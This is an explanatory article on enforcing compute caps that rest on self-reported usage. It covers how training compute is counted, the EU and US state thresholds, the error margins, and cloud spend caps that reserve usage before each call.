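# Enforcing compute caps on self-reported usage data

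## What is a compute cap, and who supplies the meter reading?

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation someone may use, whether a company training an AI model, a customer of a cloud service, or a software agent charging its owner's account. Caps appear in proposals for AI regulation, in contracts and in account settings. They all depend on knowing how much the capped party has used so far, and very often that party supplies the figure itself.

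"Compute" means the computation an AI system uses, either in training, when a developer builds the model, or in inference, when the finished model answers requests. It attracts rule-makers because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips that draw a great deal of power and come from a few manufacturers. They add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is true of some parts of a usage figure but doubtful for others, and the doubtful parts cause much of the trouble with caps.

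### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that the totals come as powers of ten. Data centres mostly keep time instead, in GPU-hours: one AI chip in use for one hour. To get from one to the other, multiply the chip's peak speed by the seconds in an hour and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job really reaches. For an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation:

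1 GPU-hour ≈ 10^15 × 3,600 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The total is 1.1 × 10^18 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.8 × 10^18 at 50%. An outsider can count chips and measure elapsed time, but the utilisation figure normally comes from the developer's own software.

Companies also run several kinds of chip at once, so they need a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular public reports of how AI companies use their compute, and would have each company publish its conversion ratios. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s but the company counts it as 2, a fifth of the usage on those chips goes unreported, even if every hour is logged correctly.

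Customers of AI services usually see their usage measured in tokens or money. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes or generates. A large model uses far more computation per token than a small one, and prices change, so a cap on tokens or dollars limits compute only loosely.

### Caps, thresholds, quotas and alerts

A compute cap is a limit on how much compute a company may use. It can apply to a single training run, to a month's use, or to the share of a company's compute that goes to one kind of work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for a limit on the percentage of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, meaning research and development that makes AI systems more capable. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses a figure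 of 15%.

Minimums for some uses of compute can cap the rest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation, would require companies to devote at least, say, 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else.

A threshold triggers extra duties but doesn't prevent further growth, much as a small business must register for sales tax once its turnover reaches a set level but may keep growing. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators in the US and EU use training compute thresholds to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. Some thresholds count chips rather than operations. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a supplier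 to get a licence before sending chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the government refuses the licence, the threshold becomes a cap for that data centre.

A supplier enforces a quota by setting a limit in advance and refusing requests that exceed it. Cloud companies set quotas on how many chips an account may run at once. Such a quota is a poor substitute for a cap on total use, because an account with a quota of 100 chips can run all of them around the clock and use 72,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month.

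A budget alert sends a message but doesn't stop spending. A customer who mistakes it for a cap will learn that they overspent when the bill arrives.

### Who reads the meter

Most cloud and AI providers measure their customers' usage themselves, as electricity suppliers do. They charge by the chip-hour or token, so they gain from a high count, and a customer who sees only the total has little to check it against.

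The temptation can reverse when the reading goes to someone else. Sastry and colleagues include required reports of training compute, from cloud providers as well as developers, in their list of possible policies. A provider with a valuable customer close to a limit gains from a low count in that report, because a customer who reaches the limit stops buying. The same company could have reason to run high on the invoice and low on the official return. (Two different totals for the same month would be awkward to explain, which is a good reason to compare them.)

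A developer that owns its chips has no supplier's invoice for their use, so it measures its own usage. Dean and Larsen want such companies to keep a database that records who ran each workload, the type of chip, the period and the number of GPU-hours. Their invented sample includes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours. A company under a cap benefits from recording less of whatever the cap restricts, while a company that must devote at least 70% of its compute to customers has reason to record doubtful jobs as customer service.

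A third party can also meter both sides, as an auditor or through a sealed device. It has no direct stake in the reading, though an auditor has some reason to be less thorough when the company it audits selects and pays it. More fundamentally, outsiders see less. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on checking what AI developers do, notes that audits require access and trust, and that rivals may struggle to find an auditor they all trust. The brief also considers tamper-detecting power meters on the chips, which could show how much energy a chip draws but not what it is computing.

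### Three claims in one figure

Whoever submits a usage report makes three claims, even if it gives only a single total. They claim that each listed workload used the stated amount of compute (quantity), that each was the kind of work described (category), and that the report omits no chips or workloads (completeness). Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

For a cap on total usage, quantity and completeness fit into one line:

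true usage = reported usage + under-counted usage + omitted usage

Suppose a company has a cap of 100,000 GPU-hours a month and reports 90,000. The jobs on its list really took 96,000, because its software stopped the clock whenever a job crashed and restarted. Another 8,000 went on a rented cluster that nobody connected to the logging system. True usage is 90,000 + 6,000 + 8,000 = 104,000, so the company is 10,000 under its cap on paper and 4,000 over it in fact. An inspector who found only the clock error would correct the total to 96,000 and pass the company. One who found only the rented cluster would arrive at 98,000 and pass it too. Nobody in this story has lied. (When a seller inflates a bill, the under-counted term is negative.)

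Filing usage under the wrong category doesn't change the total, so a cap on one type of work needs a fourth term for misfiled usage. Suppose a company uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours, may use up to 15% of them for capabilities R&D, and reports 140,000 in that category. It files another 30,000 under safety research, but those hours went mostly into improving the next model, so the real share is 17%. A power meter on the building wouldn't reveal the error because the reported total is correct.

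People who want such caps concede that capabilities research is hard to define. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects companies to know far more than regulators about which is which, so it proposes making companies publish their safety work rather than having an official classify it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to escape the label. They would rather err by counting harmless work as capabilities research, and observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They reject that rule because companies could not then put spare compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads information about what those models can do. Dean and Larsen warn that misclassification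 can happen without explicit deception, which seems right, since a research manager can use a vague definition to meet a target without lying.

Checking that a usage report is complete takes different evidence from checking the jobs it lists. An auditor who doubts a listed job can ask for its code, data and owner, but has nothing to ask about when a job is missing from the list. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore divides the auditor's work into two tasks, confirming that the compute in view went where the company claims and confirming that there is no hidden use outside that view. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws the same line between declared (self-reported) and undeclared uses. It further divides undeclared uses by whether they run in a data centre that inspectors know about.

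Leaving usage out of a report is especially damaging when the cap is set as a share of total compute. In the earlier example, the company reported 1,000,000 GPU-hours, with 140,000 of them, or 14%, for capabilities R&D. Even if those 140,000 are counted correctly, the company could rent another 100,000 GPU-hours elsewhere, use them all for capabilities R&D and not report them. Its true share would then be 240,000 out of 1,100,000, or nearly 22%.

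A report can also be incomplete because the developer defined the project too narrowly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses in developing the final system, which would stop a developer from reporting only the last training run. It also notes that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on top of a shared base), and suggests that regulators may do better to regulate a developer or a family of models than each model separately. A cap on each model would give developers a reason to divide one project into several.

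### Stopping excess use or finding it later

To prevent excess use, someone who can refuse a job must know how much of the allowance remains and the most the job could use. A cloud provider can often know both for its own customers, and can use that knowledge to make a reservation, which deducts an amount from the allowance before the work starts. But the provider doesn't know what the customer is running at a competitor's data centre.

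The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version for large training runs. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check the notification before granting access to the chips. The providers can check only a plan at that stage, and even an honest plan can turn out wrong if a run goes badly and the developer restarts it. Sastry and colleagues also list a cap that would work without usage reports, by physically limiting the connections between chips.

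Detecting a breach afterwards requires records of what ran and something outside the company's control to compare them with. It also takes time. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, but 10,000 H100s in constant use would run for 3.36 million GPU-hours before the first report was due, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the 40% utilisation used above. How much this delay matters depends on the cap's purpose. A refund can correct an overcharged account, but if the cap was meant to prevent a dangerous model from being created, an accurate report two weeks later is not much use.

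The category of a piece of compute can change after the work is done. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, serving customers is a permitted use of compute, but if the output is later used for training, the compute that produced it counts towards capabilities. A log entry that was correct when the company made it could therefore be wrong a month later. No check before the job can settle the category, so a cap of this kind needs records that track the data as well as the chips.

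In its brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says self-reporting does not replace external oversight, but it expects verification to begin with self-reports, tamper-resistant audit trails or both, because sophisticated checks built into chips would take years to spread. The most optimistic experts estimate that hardware strong enough to use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. So for some time most caps will start from the user's or the seller's own figures. Whether they hold will depend on which of the three claims (quantity, category and completeness) someone else can check, who does the checking, and how much it costs.

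## Which rules rest on self-reported compute, and how is it counted?

The EU and several American states have passed laws on advanced AI that set thresholds for training compute rather than caps. Under each law, the developer calculates its own compute use. A cap on training compute has so far only been proposed, and it would require a more exact count than these laws do.

### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market, usually its developer, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the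 duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must estimate its own training compute before the main training run starts, because by then it has planned the run and set aside the chips. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use, since later training could still push it over the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the developer calculated it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

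A developer whose reported compute is above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must provide the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it is below 10^25 FLOP but has equivalent capabilities or impact, or if its developer should have notified the Commission and didn't.

California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes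 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its threshold as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so training with integer arithmetic counts too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised. The Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2027, but a year later it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two laws don't require. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement will apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

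That audit will be of limited help in checking the compute figure. It covers a developer's compliance with the law, and the law applies only to developers above 10^26. A company that wrongly puts its largest model at 9 × 10^25 would conclude that it has no frontier model and needs no auditor, so the kind of error that most needs checking could go unaudited.

### Rules that ended and a cap that never began

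The federal government had a compute threshold before any of these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set it at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order also relied on self-reporting. According to Heim and Koessler, companies above the general threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, records that this duty lapsed on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

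The US also came close to a real cap, though on chips rather than training. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set a fixed allocation of advanced AI chips for most countries. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Shipping records show how many chips went to a country, so the allocations didn't depend on how a developer counted the FLOP in a training run.

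A cap on training itself does depend on that count. The strictest proposal Rahman found in the literature is a 2025 draft international agreement by Scher and others. It would ban pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a mass of general data) above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal under monitoring, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be registered. That includes clusters that are very small by industry standards. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

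These limits are far below current practice. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold and 38 times the proposed ban. The Commission wants to be notified of a model that size, whereas the treaty would prohibit it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) note that some countries may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement, and want verification in addition to whatever the parties report about themselves.

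### Two ways to count a run

The EU guidelines let developers count compute by any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. They describe two widely used methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips.

The design-based method, which the guidelines call architecture-based, needs the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens in training. In training, the computer runs each token forward through the model to make a prediction, then works backward to find out how each parameter should change. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an expert study for the Commission, put the forward pass at roughly two operations per parameter and the backward pass at twice that. Two plus four makes six, so:

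training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The hardware-based method applies the conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP to the whole run:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 140 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 8,000 H100s for 36 days at 40% utilisation.

By design: 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP

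By hardware: 8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (36 × 86,400 seconds) = 0.995 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results differ by just over 1%, far less than the smallest margin of error anyone could hope for in practice, but only the first exceeds the EU threshold.

Real estimates agree less well. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough public information to use both. They also cite earlier work in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

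Even a careful and honest user can misapply each formula. In the first, tokens count every time the model trains on them. In one example from the guidelines, a developer trains on a set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the count is 10 trillion. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count just those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all of them makes the result 15 times too high. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts, though this is usually minor. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the simple one.

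The peak speed in the second formula must match the number format used in training. A chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second if each number takes up half as many bits, and the guidelines count every operation equally, however short the numbers. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but uses the peak speed for 16-bit numbers will therefore count only about half its compute, unless it measured utilisation against the same wrong speed, in which case the errors cancel.

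Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because an outsider can check the number of chips and the hours more easily than the size of the model and its training data, which companies guard closely. But the method counts everything the chips did during the run. If a rule exempts some kinds of work, the developer can't separate that work using chip-hours alone and has to rely on its knowledge of the design.

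The study recommends making developers report both estimates, so that a regulator can compare them. This is a weaker check than it looks. Engineers usually express utilisation as the speed at which the model gets through its training tokens, divided by the highest speed the chips could in theory manage. To work that out, they need to know how many operations each token takes, and that comes from the first formula:

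utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)

When this utilisation figure is put into the hardware formula, the chip terms cancel, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two reports then agree exactly, even if the developer has miscounted its tokens by half. Comparing them is informative only when the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as a measurement on the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold would catch a gross error but miss nearly everything discussed below.

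### Why honest totals differ

**Recomputation.** The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chips perform a third more arithmetic than the formula gives. If memory is so short that half of the forward pass has to be repeated a second time, recomputation adds three operations instead of two.

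In that last case, the invented run's declared total would be 10^25 FLOP, although its chips would have performed 1.5 × 10^25, because the guidelines say a developer need not count recomputation. Its utilisation could correctly be given as 60% of the chips' peak, which counts all operations, or 40%, which counts only those the design strictly required. The guidelines call for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which of these they mean. A developer that used the 60% figure would report 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% more than it needed to.

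An inspector could also be misled in the opposite direction. If a device on the chips counted 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the developer had declared 10^25, the 5 × 10^24 missing from the declaration would look like a second model.

**Estimated utilisation.** Chips rarely work near their full speed, because they wait for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues say utilisation is usually 20% to 60% when training language models. For the invented run of 8,000 chips over 36 days, 20% would mean 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 60% would mean 1.5 × 10^25. A developer that measured its training speed doesn't need to estimate utilisation, but one estimating compute before the run, as the EU rule requires, has to rely on smaller tests and past experience.

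An example in the guidelines shows how far wrong a guess can go. It describes a language model with 1 billion parameters whose training took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, assumes 50% utilisation, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the design formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, but the largest training set among the other language models in the same list is 36 trillion. Either the chips ran well below half their peak speed, or the GPU-hours covered more than training this one model. With 36 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the utilisation about 16%. The gap makes no legal difference here, because the example only illustrates the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission's rough test for whether a model counts as general-purpose, and both totals exceed it. Under a cap of 3 × 10^23, the choice between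 the two totals would decide whether the developer had broken the law.

**Failed runs.** Suppose the developer of the invented model had first spent ten days and another 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP on a version that didn't work, then started again from scratch. The guidelines exempt compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. Erben and colleagues explicitly exclude abandoned branches because, they argue, that compute advanced the field's knowledge rather than this model. A developer that took its total from the cluster's monthly log would include the failed attempt and report 28% more compute than one that followed the guidelines.

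Crashes matter less. When a chip fails, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. Llama 3's training run had a failure about every three hours, and Erben and colleagues put the resulting loss at around 1% of utilisation.

Leaving out failures makes sense if the purpose is to judge how capable one model is likely to be. It makes much less sense for a cap on how much AI development a company does, because research consists largely of attempts that fail. (A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research would have to count all of them.)

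**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. The guidelines count the compute that produced this text, including whatever the developer threw away. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts all 100. Suppose the developer of the invented model used another model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens, and kept 1 trillion of them for its training set. Writing takes only the forward pass, so the cost is:

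2 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting the compute used to generate the synthetic text raises the total from 1.0 × 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^25. But if the text is publicly accessible, the guidelines don't require anyone to count that compute, because the text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The same training run can therefore have either total, depending on whether the synthetic text is public.

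Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, much as nobody counts the effort of people who write books. They acknowledged that this conflicts with the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the law, which list synthetic data generation among the things to count. They also worried about treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. A buyer may be unable to find out how large the seller's model was or how much data the seller discarded.

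**Fine-tuning.** In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and at most 14% apart from one small robotics model. Many companies might also fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The advice soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, spent about 20% of its compute after pre-training. At 20%, a developer that counts only pre-training leaves out 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for every 10^25 it reports.

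The guidelines count later training by the same developer, or on its behalf, toward the same model's compute. A model that used 9.2 × 10^24 operations in pre-training would cross the EU threshold with about 9% more compute, possibly months after its release. If the developer freezes most of the parameters during fine-tuning, so that their values don't change, each frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six. The standard formula can then overstate the compute used in fine-tuning by up to half.

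Separate limits for pre-training and fine-tuning are also hard to apply when engineers disagree about which phase a training run belongs to. Under the treaty proposal, a developer could use 2 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, with monitoring, but fine-tuning on that scale would be illegal. If the developer trained an existing model on a large new collection of scientific papers, some engineers would call this fine-tuning and others would call it more pre-training. They could disagree about whether the developer had broken the rule even if they agreed on every number in the log. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a similar distinction because it gave fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

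### What a 30% margin does to a cap

The EU guidelines require the true total to be within 30% of the reported one, so two honest developers with identical runs can submit figures that differ by almost a factor of two. If a run took 10^25 FLOP, a developer may report 7.7 × 10^24, because adding 30% to that gives 10^25, or 1.4 × 10^25, because the true total is then less than 30% below the report. The margin covers only measurement errors, so choices about what to include, such as whether a dataset is public, can create further differences.

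A 30% error does little damage to a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024, a pace at which it rises 30% in about two months. A developer that just misses 10^25 FLOP with one model will probably pass it with the next. A developer that isn't sure whether it has reached the threshold can notify the Commission anyway, though this means some paperwork and testing. If an important model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it.

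A cap has no such cushion. Suppose the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP came with the EU's 30% margin, and a developer reported exactly 10^24. The true total could be as high as 1.3 × 10^24, and the excess of 3 × 10^23 would be three times what the same treaty would allow for fine-tuning. Even an honest developer could use up the margin, because the guidelines let developers choose their method, and a company close to its limit has a strong incentive to choose the defensible method that gives the lowest estimate.

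Over a longer period, some errors cancel. If a cap covers a year's training and the developer makes 20 separate estimates, some will be too high and others too low, so the total will usually be off by a smaller percentage than any one estimate. But errors that always run in the same direction don't cancel. A company that assumes 30% utilisation when its chips reach 40% will under-report every run, and therefore the year's total, by a quarter.

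A regulator could narrow the margin by specifying in the rule which formula to use, what utilisation means, whether recomputation counts, and how to treat failed runs and synthetic data. It matters more that all developers use the same method than that the method is fair. If they all count recomputation, the regulator can raise the limit to allow for it. The monitored zone in the treaty proposal would also help. It begins at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the banned level, so a 30% error in where monitoring begins would hardly matter, and inspectors could compare the developer's estimate with the progress of the run long before it came near the limit.

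If the regulator accepts reports up to the full limit despite the remaining error, the public bears the risk that the true figure is higher. If it demands certainty that the true figure is within the limit, the developer has to stop early. With a 30% margin and a limit of 10^24, the developer would have to stop at a reported 7.7 × 10^23, leaving nearly a quarter of its allowance unused even if its count was accurate.

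## How does reserving usage before each call hold a cap?

A developer's estimate of its own training compute can be off by 30% or more. A company that sells AI by the call (one request to a model and the model's answer) is better placed to enforce a cap, because it counts the tokens on its own machines and can refuse the next call. Even so, customers can exceed many cloud service limits because the supplier checks each limit against an outdated usage total.

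### Late figures and shared balances

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set a budget and sends them an alert when their costs reach it. It updates the figures behind these budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before the alert goes out. How far past depends on how fast the customer is spending:

overshoot ≈ rate of spending × delay

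PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* describes a developer's report that charges rose by $200 in 20 minutes, even after the developer had deleted every API key (the code a program uses to identify its account). At that rate, an 8-hour delay would cost $4,800 and a 12-hour delay $7,200. The developer's calls may have already stopped, with the bill still catching up on earlier usage, which would be another effect of late figures.

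AWS customers can attach an action to a budget, such as shutting down a rented server. But AWS warns that if its auto-scaling software manages the server, the software will restart it or launch a replacement unless a second action removes the software's permission to do so.

Other suppliers give similar warnings. Nebius, an AI cloud provider, updates its figures every few hours and advises a low threshold so customers have time to react. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* recommends setting the budget below the money available. Google also keeps tracking a month's costs for the first two days of the next month to include usage that is reported late.

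Google has since added spend caps, which do block further use. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced one for projects that use Gemini models. It takes effect after about 10 minutes, and the customer pays for any usage during the delay. For the developer above, that would be about $100. In July 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a version that covers more services and also takes effect within minutes.

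To act this quickly, Google estimates the cost before the bill is ready. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, it usually uses list prices and ignores discounts, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose access after spending about $800. Calls already running when the cap takes effect continue to the end at the customer's expense, so Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. That only works if the customer can predict its fastest rate of spending, and a program stuck in a loop may spend much faster than the customer has seen before.

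Spending can exceed a limit even when the total is up to date to the second. LiteLLM is software that a company runs between its own programs and the AI services they use. It can set a budget for each session of an AI agent, a program that makes many model calls in a row to complete a task. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the software checks before each call whether the session has used up its budget, and adds the call's cost afterwards. In the document's example, the session has a budget of $5.00, and the message refusing a further call lists spending of $5.0032.

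An overshoot of a third of a cent is negligible. An agent that makes one call at a time can exceed its budget by at most the cost of one call. But if it makes many calls at once, they can all pass the check before the total includes any of their costs.

Take an account with a cap of 100,000 tokens and no usage so far. Ten calls arrive together, and each may use up to 20,000 tokens. The software checks the total ten times, finds zero each time and lets all ten through, so the account can end up at 200,000. If it had already used 99,000 when the calls arrived, it could reach 299,000. With this kind of late check, the worst case is:

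worst total ≈ cap + (simultaneous calls × largest call)

The software needs to account for what the calls are about to use. A faster meter wouldn't help, since the calls have used nothing when the software checks.

### Reserve, execute, settle

Reservation does this in three steps. The software that admits or refuses calls, the gate for short, sits between the user and the model.

1. Reserve: before the call starts, the gate works out the most it could use and deducts that amount from the allowance. If too little remains, it refuses the call.
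2. Execute: the call runs, and something stops it if it reaches the amount reserved.
3. Settle: when the call ends, the gate replaces the reservation with the usage actually recorded and returns the remainder to the allowance.

The gate admits a new call only if:

settled usage + open reservations + upper bound of the new call ≤ cap

When the same ten calls go through this gate, each tries to reserve 20,000 tokens, and the first five bring the total to 100,000. The sixth would raise it to 120,000, which is over the cap, so the gate rejects it and the four behind it. The late check admitted all ten calls, while this gate admits only five, which together cannot use more than 100,000 tokens.

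The committed total is the sum of settled usage and open reservations. Admitting a call raises this total, but never above the cap. Running a call leaves it unchanged. Settling a call never raises it, because a call that stayed within its bound adds no more to settled usage than the gate removes from reservations. The committed total therefore never exceeds the cap. Real usage never exceeds the committed total, because each running call has used at most what the gate reserved for it, so real usage stays within the cap too.

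The drawback is that reservations tie up allowance that goes unused. Suppose each of the ten calls uses only 4,000 tokens. When the first five settle, usage stands at 20,000, and the gate can admit four more with reservations of 20,000 each. The tenth has to wait. After one of the four settles, the committed total is 84,000 (24,000 settled and 60,000 reserved), which is still too high to reserve another 20,000. The tenth call is admitted only after a second one settles. Half of the calls have to wait, even though all ten together use only 40,000 tokens, less than half the cap.

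The last part of an allowance is also hard to use. Once settled usage passes 80,000, a call that could take 20,000 can't start, even if its answer would have been short. The user can ask for a shorter maximum answer, or the gate can impose one. Microsoft describes a tool called TokenOps that limits the cost of an agent's whole task and can shorten the next call's maximum output to fit the remaining budget before it resorts to stopping the task.

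LiteLLM also reserves usage for its ordinary budgets. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that the software estimates the most a request could cost from its text and the model's prices, then reserves that amount or rejects the request if the amount doesn't fit in the budget. Afterwards it replaces the estimate with the actual cost. Reservation is on by default. An administrator can turn it off if old, unsettled reservations are blocking new calls, but LiteLLM recommends doing so only temporarily, because simultaneous requests can then exceed the budget again.

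The proof relies on three conditions, none of which real systems fully meet. The gate must check the allowance and deduct from it in a single step, something must hold each call to its bound while it runs, and every call must go through the gate.

### Checking and deducting in one step

Programmers call an operation atomic if nothing else can happen between its parts. Suppose the committed total is 80,000 and two calls, each with a bound of 20,000, reach two copies of the gate at the same moment. Both copies read 80,000, calculate that the new total would be exactly the cap of 100,000, and admit their calls. The committed total is now 120,000, although each copy applied the rule correctly. If reading the total and adding to it were one atomic step, the second copy would have read 100,000 and refused its call.

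Microsoft ran into a simpler form of this problem while testing TokenOps. One agent searched the web, another summarised its findings, and the two were supposed to share a $2 budget. But each ran as a separate process and kept its own count of spending in memory, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count to one shared ledger and checking before each call whether its worst-case cost would fit in the remaining budget.

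In that test, the summarising agent started only after the first agent had spent its money, so a shared ledger was enough. If two agents check the ledger at the same time, the check and the deduction must also be atomic, or both agents will spend the same remaining dollar.

A single ledger slows every call because, according to Microsoft, a strict check across several processes requires one trip over the network before each call. By default, TokenOps avoids this delay by reading a local copy and updating the shared ledger just after the call, but this leaves the copy wrong for a short time. LiteLLM makes a similar compromise by keeping its running totals in Redis, a fast data store. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, a user who had reached the limit may be able to keep spending until the software corrects the count. Administrators who need a hard limit can turn on a stricter mode, off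 by default, which checks spending against the main database and refuses the call if it can't confirm the total from either Redis or the database.

A few seconds of error is probably acceptable in a cap on a company's monthly bill, but it isn't acceptable in a gate that rations the last part of a legal allowance.

### Holding the call to its bound

For a language model, the gate can count the input tokens before the call starts, but nobody knows how long the answer will be. The user therefore sets a maximum, usually in a field called max_tokens, and the model stops writing when it reaches that limit. If input and output tokens count equally, the call's upper bound is the number of input tokens plus max_tokens.

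Users often leave the field empty. For money budgets, LiteLLM then falls back on the limits configured for the model, which can be far higher than a typical answer uses. For limits on tokens per minute, it reserves an estimate, which it advises administrators to set at about the 95th percentile of past answers. By design, about one call in twenty will therefore use more than the gate reserved. That is reasonable for a limit that resets every minute, but under a cap on total usage, those calls could push the user over the cap.

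On Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, a reservation can fail to be an upper bound even when the user sets a maximum. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* describes quotas on the tokens a customer may use per minute and per day, which mainly limit how fast the customer uses them. By default the daily quota is 1,440 times the per-minute quota, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so a customer who stays within the per-minute quota also stays within the daily one.

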